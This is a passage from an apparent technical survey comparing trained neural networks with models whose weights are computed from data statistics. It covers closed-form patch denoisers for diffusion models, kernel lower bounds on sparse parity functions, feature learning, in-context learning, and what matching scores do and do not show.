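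The solution is again a weighted average, but each output pixel now has its own weights. The denoiser compares the patch around the pixel with every patch of that size in the training images, and averages the centre pixels of those patches. With shift symmetry alone, it could only generate shifted copies of whole training images. With locality alone, it could combine pieces of different images, but each piece would have to stay in its original position. With both, a piece can come from any position in any image. (Near the border the choice is narrower, because most networks surround the image with zeros, which reveal where the edge is.)

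Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1). The ideal denoiser sets every pixel to tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of all the noisy pixels, so the whole picture turns one colour. If the denoiser uses only the 3 by 3 patch around each pixel, S covers just those nine pixels, and distant parts of the picture can turn different colours. In a finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition. If opposite edges join up, a picture 32 pixels wide can hold about 4.9 million such patterns.

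With photographs, the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

### The same picture from the same noise

The formula doesn't determine the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of sizes at each noise level and kept the one that best matched the trained network. The region that affects an output pixel in a trained network shrinks during generation, and the best-fitting patches end up 3 by 3 pixels. Choosing the patch sizes this way requires a network trained by gradient descent, though the denoiser itself needs no such training.

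They trained small convolutional networks of two kinds on four datasets. The ResNet's output pixels can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels, while the U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, can use all 32 by 32. They gave each network and its computed counterpart the same 100 samples of starting noise. The table gives the median r², which measures how much of the variation among the pixels of the network's picture the computed picture accounts for:

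| Dataset | Network | Local, shift-symmetric denoiser | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA (faces) | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

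The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same ones from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the picture farther apart than that develop separately, and the number of limbs can come out wrong.

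These scores depend on the number of steps used to generate the pictures. The networks took 150 steps and the formula took 20. When both took 20, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.90 for the ResNet and 0.82 for the U-Net. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this drop.

On faces, the U-Net matched better without shift symmetry, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths are always in about the same place in CelebA, and a network that receives the whole image can use this. Attention weakened the match more, because it lets distant parts of the picture affect each other directly. The U-Net with attention often produced a recognisable object where the formula produced only a mosaic with similar colours and shapes.

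### The Gaussian approximation

A much simpler denoiser uses only the mean and covariance of the training images. It is the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It subtracts the mean, multiplies each principal component of the noisy image by

λ / (λ + σ²),

where λ is the variance of the data along that component, and adds the mean back. Components that vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and the rest shrink toward zero. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that this is the best of all denoisers, linear or not, if the data follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The noise acts much like the penalty in ridge regression.

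The numbers +1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their Wiener filter at noise level σ is x/(1 + σ²). With σ = 3 and x = 3, the filter gives 0.30 and the ideal denoiser gives 0.32. With σ = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the filter gives 0.40 and the ideal denoiser gives 0.96. At high noise, the dataset's mean and covariance are nearly enough to determine the ideal denoiser's output.

*The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) reports that the Gaussian formula also accounts for most of what pretrained image models do at high noise, although the ideal denoiser matches them slightly better there. At low noise, a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians matches them better than the ideal denoiser does. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) adds that networks learn the linear behavior described by the Gaussian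 formula early in training, much as Belrose and colleagues' classifiers relied on means and covariances first. The paper also uses the formula to speed up generation.

The Wiener filter is a poor generator by itself. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, prove that a linear denoiser generates normally distributed images with the mean and covariance of the training set. For the two-number dataset, the outputs would follow a bell curve centred on 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Any two datasets with the same mean and covariance also give the same pictures. To demonstrate this, they trained one linear denoiser on faces and another on the first one's blurry output, and the two made very similar images from the same noise.

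### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the architecture of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the training images. The Wiener filter contains no convolutions, but it is still local when the data are ordinary photographs.

Two pixels are enough to show why. Let each have variance 2 and let their covariance be 1, as in the whitening example. The Wiener filter estimates each clean pixel by multiplying the two noisy ones by these weights:

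| Noise variance σ² | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.003 |

The neighbour provides useful extra evidence when the noise is strong, but as the noise weakens, the pixel's own value becomes almost enough. In photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the filter uses a wide area at first and a smaller one as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this shrinkage in trained networks.

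Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar patterns of influence, and both patterns resembled the Wiener filter's, even though attention gives the transformer direct access to the whole image. On centred faces, the patterns followed correlations between distant pixels, such as those in the two eyes.

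In another experiment, they added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. Its sensitivity pattern then contained a W. This is good evidence that the data can shape what a network responds to, at least if its architecture lets it use the whole image. A ResNet whose outputs each depend on only a 17 by 17 pixel patch couldn't have learned a larger W.

They also built a denoiser that takes its patches from the covariance, so it needs no measurements from a trained network. For each output pixel, it compares images only at the positions where the Wiener filter's weight is at least 2% of the largest weight (0.5% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). They left out shift symmetry because it didn't improve the results.

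### Comparing the computed denoisers

Niedoba and colleagues showed in 2026 that the patch-based denoisers are all versions of one formula. They differ in which pixels they compare, how they combine the resulting averages, and which images supply the patches. Niedoba and colleagues then tested them all under the same conditions. This table shows the r² from their tests and from those of Lukoianov and colleagues:

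| Denoiser | Lukoianov: CIFAR-10 | Lukoianov: CelebA-HQ | Niedoba: CIFAR-10 | Niedoba: animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −0.55 | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Local, shift-symmetric | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.66 | not tested |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Patches from covariance | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' tuned patches | not tested | not tested | 0.76 | 0.67 |
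| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

(A negative score means that a uniform picture of the average value would have been closer.)

Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser scores far lower on CIFAR-10 in Lukoianov and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. Attention layers can't explain the difference, because Lukoianov and colleagues' U-Net had none. Kamb and Ganguli had also left out normalisation layers, because these can carry information between distant pixels. The studies also differ in the number of steps and perhaps in how they calculate r². The near-perfect match may therefore apply only to networks built to be strictly local.

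The ranking of the other denoisers isn't settled either. Patches from covariance do best in all of Lukoianov and colleagues' comparisons in the table, but do worse than the plain Wiener filter in those of Niedoba and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the order reverses again when measured by squared error, which is 0.043 for the covariance patches and 0.055 for the Wiener filter. The Wiener filter, a linear formula from the 1940s, does about as well as the denoisers based on more elaborate theories.

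Niedoba and colleagues' own denoiser has the highest score of any formula on CIFAR-10, but its settings are trained rather than computed. They replaced the all-or-nothing patches with graded weights and used gradient descent to make the output resemble a trained network's. They also doubled the set of source images by adding pictures from a trained diffusion model. Even so, the denoiser matches a trained network much less closely than two trained networks match each other.

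### Same data, different architectures

A diffusion model's images depend on the details of its network as well as on its training data. Levine and Weiss trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. With the standard three pooling layers, which shrink the image, the network made new and fairly realistic faces. With four it mostly copied training images, and with two the faces were badly distorted. A version with fewer channels made blurry faces, although each output pixel could depend on the same area of the input image as in the standard version.

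They also tried denoisers with a solved readout, whose hidden layer multiplies the noisy image by a random matrix and raises the results to a power. With a power of 27, some pictures were close copies of training images and others were new. Applying the same method to local patches changed the look of the pictures but didn't make them good, so locality isn't enough to produce realistic new images.

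The two explanations of locality seem more compatible than the dispute suggests. Lukoianov and colleagues derive the Wiener filter by assuming that a denoiser responds to each pixel in the same way whatever the image, which makes it linear. The ideal denoiser comes from the same data but isn't linear, so the data alone can't explain why networks differ from it. The architecture probably strongly influences whether a network copies its training images or makes new ones, while the covariance of the images largely determines which pixels it uses. According to the survey, no current theory can predict by itself when a given model will memorise.

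### Larger models and text prompts

A formula and a network match in function if they produce nearly the same picture from the same noise, including details such as extra trouser legs. This is much stronger evidence that the formula describes what the network computes than equal realism, which two otherwise unrelated generators could achieve. But r² mostly reflects broad areas of light and colour. On CelebA-HQ, Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser scored 0.83 although it tended to erase the eyes.

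The evidence also comes from small pictures, at most 64 pixels wide and usually of a single subject. Some of Kamb and Ganguli's networks received a class label, such as "ship", and the formula can handle this by using only training images of that class. A text prompt is harder to handle because few training images, if any, have exactly the same caption. Many large generators also work on a compressed version of the image, where a patch no longer corresponds to a simple square of pixels.

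*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests how much two larger transformers, including the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3, depend on distant parts of the image. It restricts each part of the image to attending to nearby parts, although information can still travel farther over several layers. The test doesn't provide a formula that predicts the models' output.

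Computed generators are already useful when the training set is tiny. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes variations of a single picture, or changes its proportions, by applying the closed-form denoiser to patches of that picture, working from coarse to fine. With a whole dataset, the patch-based formulas take much more computation than a trained network, because they compare each noisy image with the training images at every step.

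*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's approach to models that generate symbols from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous pixel values. It derives a formula for uniform diffusion, in which the noise replaces symbols with random ones. For masked diffusion, which hides symbols, the paper shows that the generation process alone doesn't determine how a model generalises, even with locality and shift symmetry. Text would probably be difficult for either kind, as it is for long n-grams, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens even a patch of three has 125 trillion possible values. A formula that compares patches would probably need some way to treat similar ones alike to predict a text generator's output.

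## Functions that fixed features learn slowly

Computed models trail trained ones by much more on some tasks than on others. A short proof explains part of this variation for ordinary kernels and random features. Their designers choose the features before seeing any labels, and no set of features chosen in advance can suit every target (the function that produces the labels). The proof involves counting how many of a large family of unrelated targets the features can cover.

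### Counting dimensions

If each bit is −1 when on and +1 when off, the product of three chosen bits is +1 if an even number of them are on and −1 otherwise. This product is a parity function, which theorists call sparse if most of the bits don't affect it. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits from 30, and each gives a different target.

Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages zero over all inputs. For example, the parity function of bits 1, 2 and 3 is orthogonal to that of bits 1, 2 and 4. In their product, bits 1 and 2 appear twice and cancel, because (−1)² and 1² are both 1. This leaves bit 3 times bit 4, which is +1 as often as −1. The product of any two different parity functions also averages zero, so all 4,060 are orthogonal to each other. A guess with two of the three bits right therefore correlates no better with the target than a guess with none right.

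Kernel regression with n examples can learn only a weighted sum of n functions, each of which measures how similar a new input is to one example. The labels affect the weights but not the functions, so all the possible predictors lie in a space of at most n dimensions.

Each target has length 1, in the sense that its square averages 1. The best prediction is the target's projection onto the space, and its squared error is 1 minus the squared length of that projection. To add up these squared lengths for all the targets, describe the space by n directions at right angles. Each direction also has length 1, so the squares of its components along the 4,060 orthogonal targets add up to at most 1. The n directions together contribute at most n, and the average squared error over the targets is at least

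1 − n/4060.

With 1,000 examples this is about 0.75, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. Getting the average error down to 0.1 takes at least 3,654 examples. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a general version of this proof, based largely on a 1993 result by Andrew Barron. By the same argument, a reservoir's memory cannot exceed its number of nodes.

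The bound holds for any kernel, however wide the corresponding network and however the example inputs are chosen, as long as they are chosen before the labels are known. With q random features, the space has at most min(n, q) dimensions (*The merged-staircase property*, 2022), so the number of features also limits how much extra examples can help.

The bound is an average, so a kernel could do well on a few targets by including them among its features. But the Gaussian kernel and the kernels of fully connected networks treat all bits alike, so with random inputs they have the same expected error on every three-bit parity function, and the bound applies to each one. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that such kernels need at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε) examples to learn the parity function of all d bits with an error of ε. With 30 bits and an error of 0.1, that is about 367 million examples.

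A large squared error doesn't always mean poor classification. Predictions with a squared error of 0.75 could still have the right sign about 72% of the time if the part unrelated to the target is normally distributed.

### How trained networks find the relevant bits

A trained network can change its features after seeing the labels, so the bound doesn't apply to it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) trained about 200,000 networks on sparse parity functions. In one setting, with 100 bits, four relevant bits and 2,000 examples, 98% of runs at one width and 96% at another reached a test error of at most 10%. There are 3.9 million parity functions on four of 100 bits, so a fixed kernel with 2,000 examples would have an average squared error of at least 0.9995.

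*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how the gradient can reveal the relevant bits. For example, a ReLU node might have a weight of 1 on each of five bits, with the parity of bits 1 and 2 as the target and a loss that falls as the node's output becomes more correlated with the target. The node is active when most of the bits are +1, and gradient descent changes each weight by the average of target times bit, counting only inputs that activate the node.

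For bit 1, the target times the bit equals bit 2, which is usually +1 when most bits are +1. The average over all 32 inputs is 6/32. For bit 3, the target times the bit equals the product of bits 1, 2 and 3, and the average is −2/32. One step therefore raises the weights on the two relevant bits and lowers the weights on the other three by a third as much.

The difference gets smaller with more bits. To find k relevant bits among d, a node that starts this way needs about d^(k−1) examples, while a fixed kernel needs about d^k. Wide networks can learn from fewer examples because some of their random nodes start with large weights on the right bits, and these nodes need less data to find the rest. In a kernel, extra width only makes the features approximate the same fixed function more closely.

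### A few hidden directions

The same problem arises when the inputs are real numbers. A single-index target has the form g(u·x), where u is a hidden direction of length 1 and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on several hidden directions. Theorists usually assume that the d coordinates of x are independent and normally distributed.

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) reports that common fixed kernels do no better than the best linear function when the number of examples is only proportional to d, the number of inputs. Learning anything curved takes about d² examples, because there are about d²/2 squares and pairwise products of the inputs (500,500 for 1,000 inputs) and a fixed kernel cannot single out the ones that matter.

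Suppose the target equals u·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. The best linear fit leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, theory predicts that a fixed kernel won't do noticeably better. Now let a two-layer network take one gradient step on its hidden layer, starting with outputs near zero. Each node's weights move by approximately

(a constant) × (the node's readout weight) × (the average of target times input).

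For this target, the average is u/2 plus noise. With 10,000 examples, the noise in each of the 1,000 entries is about 0.007, so the noise vector has length 0.22. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with u, compared with about 0.03 for a random node. After the step, the nodes respond to u·x with different strengths, and a solved readout can combine them into a curve.

Ba and colleagues proved that after one gradient step with a small learning rate, the network improves on random features but can't beat the best linear function. A larger step, with a learning rate that grows as the square root of the width, lets it do so for some targets. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) shows an example where a network with random features learns only a straight line, but fits the target curve accurately after one step on 2.5 examples per input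 dimension.

The average of target times input is a data statistic that Hebb's rule also computes. A designer could calculate it and add it to random weights without running gradient descent, so these targets are hard for features that ignore the labels but not for computed weights in general.

Some targets need a different statistic. If the target is (u·x)² − 1, the average of target times input is zero because opposite inputs have the same label. But the average of target times xxᵀ is 2uuᵀ, whose leading eigenvector is u. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can use this kind of statistic. Early in training, gradient descent changes each node's weights much like repeated multiplication by a similar matrix would. This stage must last long enough to reduce the noise but end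 before all the nodes follow the strongest direction and lose the others.

With the right number of steps, the network needs slightly more than d examples, while an earlier analysis of similar networks required d². No method can succeed with far fewer than d. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a polynomial target, and a matrix that reveals all the hidden directions. Zhang and colleagues note that spectral methods, which find the eigenvectors directly, were already known to need about d examples.

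Analyzing one step also explains little about the rest of training. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) calculates how one step changes every layer of a linear network, but leaves open whether these changes predict what the network learns later.

### Gradient descent also struggles

Parity functions are hard for gradient descent too. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on parity functions of randomly chosen subsets of any size. With about 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance. But Barak and colleagues' networks learned parity functions of two to four bits out of 30, in at least a fifth of runs at the best learning rate. The difference is the number of possible targets. There are 27,405 subsets of four bits out of 30, and over a billion subsets of any size.

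Orthogonality also makes these functions hard to learn from gradients. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that when the possible targets are orthogonal, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared size of at most a constant divided by the number of targets. With a billion targets, the gradient is nearly the same whichever one is correct, and a small amount of noise hides the difference.

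Edelman and colleagues turned this into a trade-off. For training to work reliably, the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples has to be at least roughly the number of possible targets. A network can therefore make up for a lack of examples with more nodes or longer training, but a kernel can't. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the number of examples and nodes a network needs is only a fixed power of d times a factor exponential in k. This is hard to reconcile with the trade-off, and the paper cites Edelman and colleagues, whose theorem requires about d^k nodes when examples are few. The network's advantage is clearer when there are two relevant bits. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that a fairly small network needs only about d examples in that case.

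If the labels contain no mistakes, solving equations works much better than either method. Each label shows whether an even or odd number of the relevant bits are on, which gives a linear equation in 30 unknowns, one for each bit. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds the relevant bits from 40 random examples with a failure rate below 0.1%.

A formula can then supply the network. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the weights that separate the two answers by the widest margin when the activation function raises its input to the power k. The hidden weights are equal in size on the relevant bits and zero elsewhere, and trained networks approach this solution. For two bits, two nodes are enough, because

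(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

This method computes all of the network's weights, but it works only if we already know that the target is a parity function. A few wrong labels also make the elimination fail, and researchers believe that no fast method exists for noisy labels.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) gives a cleaner example of what training adds. Its proof holds for every distribution of inputs, whereas earlier proofs assumed a particular one. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits, and the answer is yes if at least one block matches the pattern required for that block. A two-layer ReLU network takes one gradient step on its hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient component, and then trains its readout. Training time grows roughly as e^(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, while a linear classifier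 on fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) features for some constant c. However, the network has a separate group of nodes for each block, so the division of the input is built into its architecture. The advantage is also guaranteed only for very large problems.

### Kernels with more structure

A kernel can also be designed around known structure in the task. If the 30 bits form a ring and the three relevant ones are always next to each other, only 30 targets are possible, and 30 features can represent them all. If the target adds up the same three-bit product over every position, a single feature is enough. Convolution and pooling build this kind of structure into a kernel. In *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021) calculate how much each operation reduces the number of examples that one-layer kernels need. If shifting an image doesn't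 change the answer, pooling over the whole image can divide that number by as much as the number of positions, according to *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021).

On CIFAR-10, such pooling raised the accuracy of both Arora and colleagues' kernels and their trained networks by 8 to 10 points, so the gap between the two remained.

A kernel can also adapt to the labels, as the recursive feature machine does. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, use a simpler version that rescales each input separately. They tested it on 200 random bits with the target

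x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

An ordinary Laplace kernel still has a large error with around 40,000 examples. But it learns the linear part early, and with about 24 examples its slopes are already clearly largest for the first three bits. Zhu and colleagues multiply each input by the square root of its average squared slope, refit the kernel to new examples, and repeat. This gave lower errors than the best neural networks they trained across several widths, depths and learning rates.

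The method also worked with 500 bits and the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, where only the first two bits have linear terms. Once it has found those two, it can detect the third, and then the fourth. A parity function of k bits has no simpler terms to start from. According to the theory, the reweighted kernel then needs about d^(k−1/2) examples and a network about d^(k−1), so training keeps an advantage.

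### Natural data

Perhaps such targets are rare outside mathematics. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) argues that kernels do well on images because images vary mainly in a few directions, and the labels depend mostly on those directions. To test this, the researchers added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, which made the variation more even across directions, and the accuracy of random features and kernels fell rapidly. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' formula, in which kernels learn the high-variance components first.

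Edelman and colleagues tested whether their findings about parity functions also apply to 16 real tables of data, such as credit records. They used wide networks and, in some versions, started each node in the first layer with only two nonzero weights. Greater width and sparse starting weights both tended to help, especially with little data. With all the training data, their best networks had lower errors than random forests on seven tables, higher errors on eight and the same error on one. With 1% of the data, the forests had lower errors on 14 tables.

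Random forests also choose which inputs to use after seeing the labels, so this test doesn't show how much worse a fixed kernel would do. On Radhakrishnan and colleagues' mostly small datasets, even a fixed Laplace kernel beat a neural network. The worst cases therefore seem to matter little for small tabular datasets. They may matter more for ImageNet, where the gap between computed and trained features is much larger, but no one has shown that hidden parity-like structure causes that gap.

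### In-context learning and multi-step computation

Language models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Researchers have built transformers by hand that do this for simple tasks, which proves that the architecture can carry out a known algorithm. Computing the weights from statistics of the training data is a much harder requirement.

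Linear regression is the best-understood case. Suppose a prompt contains the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the targets 1, 2 and 2, and the model has to apply the slope 11/14 to a new input. Attention can add up products to get 11 and 14, but dividing them is harder. Gradient descent avoids the division by repeatedly multiplying and adding, and an earlier hand-built attention layer performs one such step. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that divides directly but approximately, using layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector by its spread. In the same paper, a transformer trained on this task mainly learned the closed-form calculation.

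Other trained transformers do use gradient steps. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that one simplified model, when given its best weights, performs a single gradient step, adjusted by a matrix that rescales and mixes the inputs. Each additional layer can perform another step.

Small transformers can also learn to count within the prompt. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified two-layer model on text from trigram models with five possible tokens. At first, its attention was uniform and it ignored token order. By the end of training, one attention head in the first layer attended to the token two positions back, which let the model estimate trigram probabilities from whatever text it received. An ordinary program can compute the same estimates directly from counts in the prompt.

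Parity functions are again the usual test for multi-step computation. Learning to compute the parity of 30 bits in one step is very hard, but a model can instead keep a running parity and update it one bit at a time. Each update has only four possible inputs, so a small table could handle it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers learn sparse parity functions efficiently if they write out intermediate steps, and that gradient-based training has difficulty without them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable bound for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out its steps, and a much weaker one when it doesn't. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the steps, and including them in the training data removes it.

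Nobody seems to have used ordinary text to compute weights that let a model learn a new task from a prompt or work out a long answer step by step. The formulas from Im and colleagues come closest, but they cover only associations between tokens early in training. Nobody seems to have hand-built a circuit that follows instructions or reasons at length in everyday language either, probably because no one can write down the algorithm it would have to carry out.

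## What a match does and does not show about training

When a model computed from word counts scores as well as a trained one, it is tempting to conclude that the trained one only learned to count words. For any data statistic S, the full argument is:

1. A model computed from S matches a trained model in score.
2. Two models with the same score compute the same function.
3. Two models that compute the same function used the same information.
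4. The computed model used only S.

So training learned only S.

The first premise is often true. For example, vectors computed from M\* came within two points of word2vec on analogies. But each match applies to a particular test and amount of data, and the argument's later steps are harder to defend.

### From the same score to the same function

Two highly accurate models must agree on most answers, however they work inside. Trained models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures.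 *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also reports that pairing models from different families barely reduces their shared errors. Perhaps accurate models converge on the same function, and a model with computed weights would too if it were accurate enough.

But shared errors can also come from the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A law student might well choose it too, without otherwise resembling a language model. These studies also compare trained models with each other, so they are weak evidence about a model built from counts.

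A better test compares the errors one by one. The standard measure is error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For Konda's elliptic-curve transformers, the expected agreement is 98.2% and the observed agreement is 99.2%, which gives a κ of about 0.55. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if the two models are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time.

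κ is hard to interpret when the two networks' accuracies differ. SoftHebb scored 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and a network trained with backpropagation scored 87.0%, so their κ couldn't exceed 0.76 even if SoftHebb missed every image that the backpropagation network missed. κ is also noisy, and in Klein and colleagues' simulations its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test inputs. Because κ ignores which wrong answer a model gives, it is worth reporting alongside Kim and colleagues' measure.

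Ordinary test data can completely hide a difference between models. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' photographs of trucks and airplanes, a model that used only the colour of the star could score as well as one that used the shapes, until someone swapped the colours. Shifted test data, which differ systematically from the training data, can reveal such differences. *LAION-C* (2025) compares vision models with people on unusual images and reports error consistencies of only 0.15 to 0.45.

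Average scores on shifted data are less informative. On CIFAR-10.1, the gap between Shankar and colleagues' kernel and the corresponding network almost doubled, but both models made a little over twice as many errors as before, and the ratio between their error rates fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.4. The gap may have widened because the new images are harder, rather than because the models compute different functions. Comparing their predictions image by image could help to settle this, but studies of computed networks seldom do so. The denoiser studies do compare individual pictures, and there a second trained network matches the first more closely than any formula does.

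### From the same function to the same information

If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final features differ only by an invertible linear transformation, as long as the features and unembedding vectors of one network span the whole space. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives this theorem, and *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends an approximate version to earlier layers under further conditions.

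Real networks never have exactly the same output probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost identical probabilities and still have features that no linear transformation can match. Suppose a network with two-dimensional features puts cats, dogs, cars and trucks at the north, east, south and west of a circle, and another network swaps the dogs and the cats. If each class's unembedding vector points towards that class's position and has length 10, both networks give the right class a probability of 99.99%. But cars are opposite cats in the first network and opposite dogs in the second. A linear transformation keeps opposite points opposite, so it can't turn one network's features into the other's.

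The two networks in this example differ only in how they rank very unlikely answers. For a picture of a cat, one gives "dog" a probability of about 0.00005 and the other about 0.000000002. A distance based on the logits, the scores before the softmax, reflects this difference, and a small enough logit distance guarantees similar features. Nielsen and colleagues also found networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well but had dissimilar features, so the problem occurs in practice too.

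Even identical features wouldn't show what information went into making them. "The information a model used" can mean the information in an input that affects the model's output, or the information in the training data that determined its weights. Two models that give the same output for every possible input respond to the same information in each input, but their weights could still come from different information.

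Two systems can give identical outputs even if they were built differently and work differently inside. For example, someone could run a network that has learned a parity function of 30 bits on all 1.07 billion possible inputs and record its answers in a lookup table. The table would compute the same function as the network, so no test of outputs could distinguish them, even on shifted data. But building the table requires none of the training examples. The table also works differently inside, because changing one entry changes one answer, while changing one of the network's weights could change millions.

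A short formula that agrees with a network on new photographs must capture something about how the network's output depends on its input, because there are too many photographs to list their outputs in a table. This is why the agreement between computed and trained denoisers is impressive. But a formula can still get its information from the trained network. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) describes a kernel that reproduced a small trained network's outputs on new points to within rounding error. Computing this kernel requires the network's whole path through training, so the match is no evidence that anyone could skip the training.

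### Hidden search

The best reason to believe that a computed model used only S is that its formula lists its inputs. Anyone can check that M\* requires only the frequencies of words and word pairs.

However, naming a formula's inputs isn't always informative. A long enough n-gram is the whole text, so the claim that a network learned "only n-gram counts" rules out nothing unless it limits n. What the formula does with its inputs also matters. PMI and M\* contain the same information about a text, but vectors factorised from PMI do very badly on analogies.

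A more serious objection is that the designer may have chosen S, the architecture or the settings after studying trained networks. Kamb and Ganguli chose their patch sizes to match a trained denoiser. Karkada and colleagues derived M\* from the word2vec loss. The best image kernels use convolution and pooling, which people had refined by training networks. These choices let the results of earlier training influence the formula, even though the computed model itself isn't trained.

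Such a search inflates scores. Suppose a designer tries 20 formulas on a test of 100 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The designer can easily correct for this by retesting that formula on new questions, where it will average 80%.

The other effect remains on any test, but choosing one of 1,000 formulas can convey at most 10 bits of information about trained networks. The vectors computed from M\* contain 2 million numbers, so nearly all the information in them must come from the counts. But a few bits can help a lot. Convolution and pooling take only a few sentences to describe, and they greatly improved the image kernels.

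Hidden search doesn't invalidate the match. Given the formula, S still determines the weights, but the match can't explain how anyone would have known to use that formula. Trained networks benefit from hidden search too, since people chose their architectures and losses after many earlier experiments. The fairest test would fix the formula in advance and apply it to a new kind of data, with the same limit on tuning for the trained network.

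### Word grounding and co-occurrence

S may account for what a network has learned at one stage of training but not at a later one. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked grounding, which is how networks link words to the things they refer to. They trained small models on transcripts of adults talking with children, which include descriptions of the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so nothing in the input marked the "book" in a scene and the "book" in a sentence as the same word.

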